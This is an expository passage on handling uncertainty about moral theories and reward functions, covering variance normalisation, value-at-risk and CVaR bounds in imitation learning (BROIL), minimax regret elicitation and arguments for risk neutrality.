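Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range. Andrew Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, since one could equalise many other features instead. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the choice of feature isn't arbitrary if the aim is to give theories "equal say" in proportion to credence, but that equalising ranges doesn't achieve this. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion people in agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which acts are either permissible or wrong, with little in between. If the ranges are equal, lying to a murderer to save her family is as bad on the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the truth even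 if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

They prefer equal variance for two reasons. First, a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice. If we treat a theory's scores as coordinates, their distance from that point of indifference is proportional to their standard deviation, so equal variance puts every theory equally far from it. The second reason is based on voting power. Starting from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided, a tiny increase in any theory's credence should improve the expected result by the same amount, as measured by that theory, and only equal variance achieves this.

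The main objection is that variance depends on how we count options. In one of the book's examples, one theory scores four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of scores have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two trivially different versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories need rescaling although nothing of moral importance has changed. The reply is to give each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and leaves both variances at 54.

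This solves the splitting problem but does not settle what the original sizes should be. For an agent with a reward function, we would have to decide whether "take the 0.6, and turn left if ever at the junction" and "take the 0.6, and turn right if ever at the junction" are one policy or two.

Gustafsson also objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory. For example, suppose we rescale at every decision, three theories are equally likely, and someone faces three offers. Each offer gains 1 according to two theories and loses 10 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. Because there are only two options, accept or refuse, rescaling makes the difference between them the same size for every theory. The two theories in favour then outweigh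 the one against, so the person accepts all three offers and ends up with a total of −8 according to each theory. Using one fixed scale for the whole series would avoid this particular loss.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on these methods with MacAskill and Ord, concedes that the search for a principled normalisation had "in a certain sense" failed. Normalisation is a reasonable fallback when the hypotheses share no common unit, but the resulting number depends partly on the convention chosen.

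### Why no averaged reward represents caution

Now suppose the hypotheses do share a unit, but the agent also cares how badly it might do if an unfavourable hypothesis is true. At the fork's junction, always turning left has a worst-case value of 0, as does always turning right, because each turn earns a reward under only one hypothesis. Tossing a coin to choose has an expected value of 0.5 under either hypothesis, so its worst case is 0.5.

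Under any single reward function, the value of tossing a coin to choose between the two turns is the average of their values, so the toss can't be strictly better than both. An averaged reward is still a single reward function, so it can at most make all three options tie.

Partial caution has the same effect. Suppose the agent maximises its average result over the worst 50% of outcomes, measured by probability. If $p$ is the probability of hypothesis 1, turning left is worth 0 when $p$ is at most one half and $2p - 1$ when it is higher. Because of the kink at $p = 1/2$, the objective is not linear in the posterior, so the proof of the mean-reward theorem fails where it first uses the mean reward.

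### Putting a bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum wanted a robot that has learned from demonstrations to be able to report how far its policy might fall short of optimal. They measure this shortfall as the policy's loss under each hypothesis, $V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$. Scale matters here too, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies the loss by the same constant, so they normalise the feature weights.

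The method samples reward functions from the posterior, solves the problem for each, calculates the policy's loss and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The 95th percentile is the value at risk. To allow for sampling error, the method uses a loss slightly further along the list. With 1,000 independent samples, it would use the 961st loss instead of the 950th for 95% confidence.

In 200 random grid worlds, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of trials. An earlier theoretical guarantee gave bounds of 143 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations, and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

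A driving simulation compared this bound with one that assumes the worst possible reward function. The learner saw one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes and then assessed three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
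| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it is calculated for a person who cares only about which lane the car is in. The value-at-risk bound ranks the drivers correctly because such a person is unlikely, given the demonstration.

The bound is only as reliable as the posterior. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the learner assumed near-perfect demonstrations, the bound often underestimated the true loss. In a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), Brown and Niekum also use the bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. In a small example, the bound fell below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, and the third added no information.

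### Trading the mean against the worst cases

Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, and value at risk also ignores how bad the results beyond the percentile are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of the posterior. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

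$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is either the policy's value or its advantage over the demonstrator. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the mean-reward rule, and $\lambda = 0$ considers only the worst cases. A policy's value under each sampled reward is still linear in its discounted frequencies, so a computer can solve the problem as a linear program, in polynomial time.

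One test used a factory machine that ages in four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very costly, especially when the machine is old. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and CVaR covering the worst 1%, the mean-reward policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate policies gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst cases.

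In a second test, a demonstration suggested that white squares were better than red ones but not by how much. The mean-reward policy took a shortcut through red. A cautious policy avoided red altogether when its value was measured relative to the demonstrator's. When its value was measured on its own, it crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a longer route crosses more of them.

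Brown and colleagues report that BROIL outperformed two established methods in this test on both average and worst-case results. They scored every method on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the comparison shows that the algorithm achieves its objective but not that the objective suits the true reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method also offers policies for risk-averse users.

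### Minimax regret

An agent may have a set of possible reward functions but no probabilities. The most familiar rule for this case, maximin, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_R \big[V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)\big].$$

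When an agent averages regret, the optimal values are the same for every policy and have no effect on its choice. They do affect the choice when it takes the maximum, as this example shows:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Option B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin selects A, and minimax regret selects B. If we subtract 20 from both options' values under hypothesis 2, maximin switches to B, although the difference between the options hasn't changed. Regret stays the same because it is measured from each hypothesis's own optimum. CVaR applied to values is sensitive to such shifts, as maximin is, so a cautious agent may need a common zero as well as a common scale, even in problems of fixed length. Minimax regret still needs a common scale. If we multiply the values under hypothesis 1 by 20 in the original table,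 B's largest regret becomes 20 and the rule selects A.

Regan and Boutilier used regret to choose which questions to ask a user, each about whether a particular reward exceeded a given number. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, their method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because the questions covered only rewards that could affect the choice of policy. In a computing problem with 900 state-action pairs, the questions covered about 12% of the pairs, compared with about 68% for the corresponding maximin method. Except in the early stages, the regret method even raised the worst-case value more than maximin did, because its questions were more informative. However, exact minimax regret was feasible to compute only for small problems.

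### In defence of risk neutrality

MacAskill and colleagues treat risk neutrality as the default for moral uncertainty. One argument for it is that utilities derived from preferences over lotteries already include a person's attitude to risk. If someone prefers a certain £4 to an even chance of £10 or nothing, their utility for £4 is more than half their utility for £10. Penalising the spread of outcomes as well would count the same caution twice. This argument covers risk within each hypothesis, but someone could still want extra protection against being wrong about which hypothesis is true.

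A stronger argument is that extra caution can make an agent abandon its own plans. Consider an agent that scores each option by giving equal weight to its mean reward and to the average of its worst half. Four hypotheses are equally likely, and every option yields 0 under the first two. Under the other two, a safe option yields 4, while a gamble yields 10 under the third hypothesis and 1 under the fourth. At the start, the worst half averages 0 for both options, so the agent plans to gamble, which scores 1.375 against 1 for the safe option. If it then learns that one of the last two hypotheses is true, the safe option scores 4 and the gamble 3.25, so it switches to the safe option, even though it foresaw this news and had already allowed for it. An agent that maximises the mean prefers the gamble both times.

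The cautious agent can avoid the reversal by committing to its first plan, as an agent with inconsistent discounting can. Brown and colleagues make a more practical case for caution. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should slow down or steer around it, while a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on. But a risk-neutral car would also slow down if its hypotheses gave a collision a large enough penalty. The best reason to add caution is that the posterior may understate the chance of a disaster. Even so, CVaR protects the agent only against reward functions among its hypotheses.
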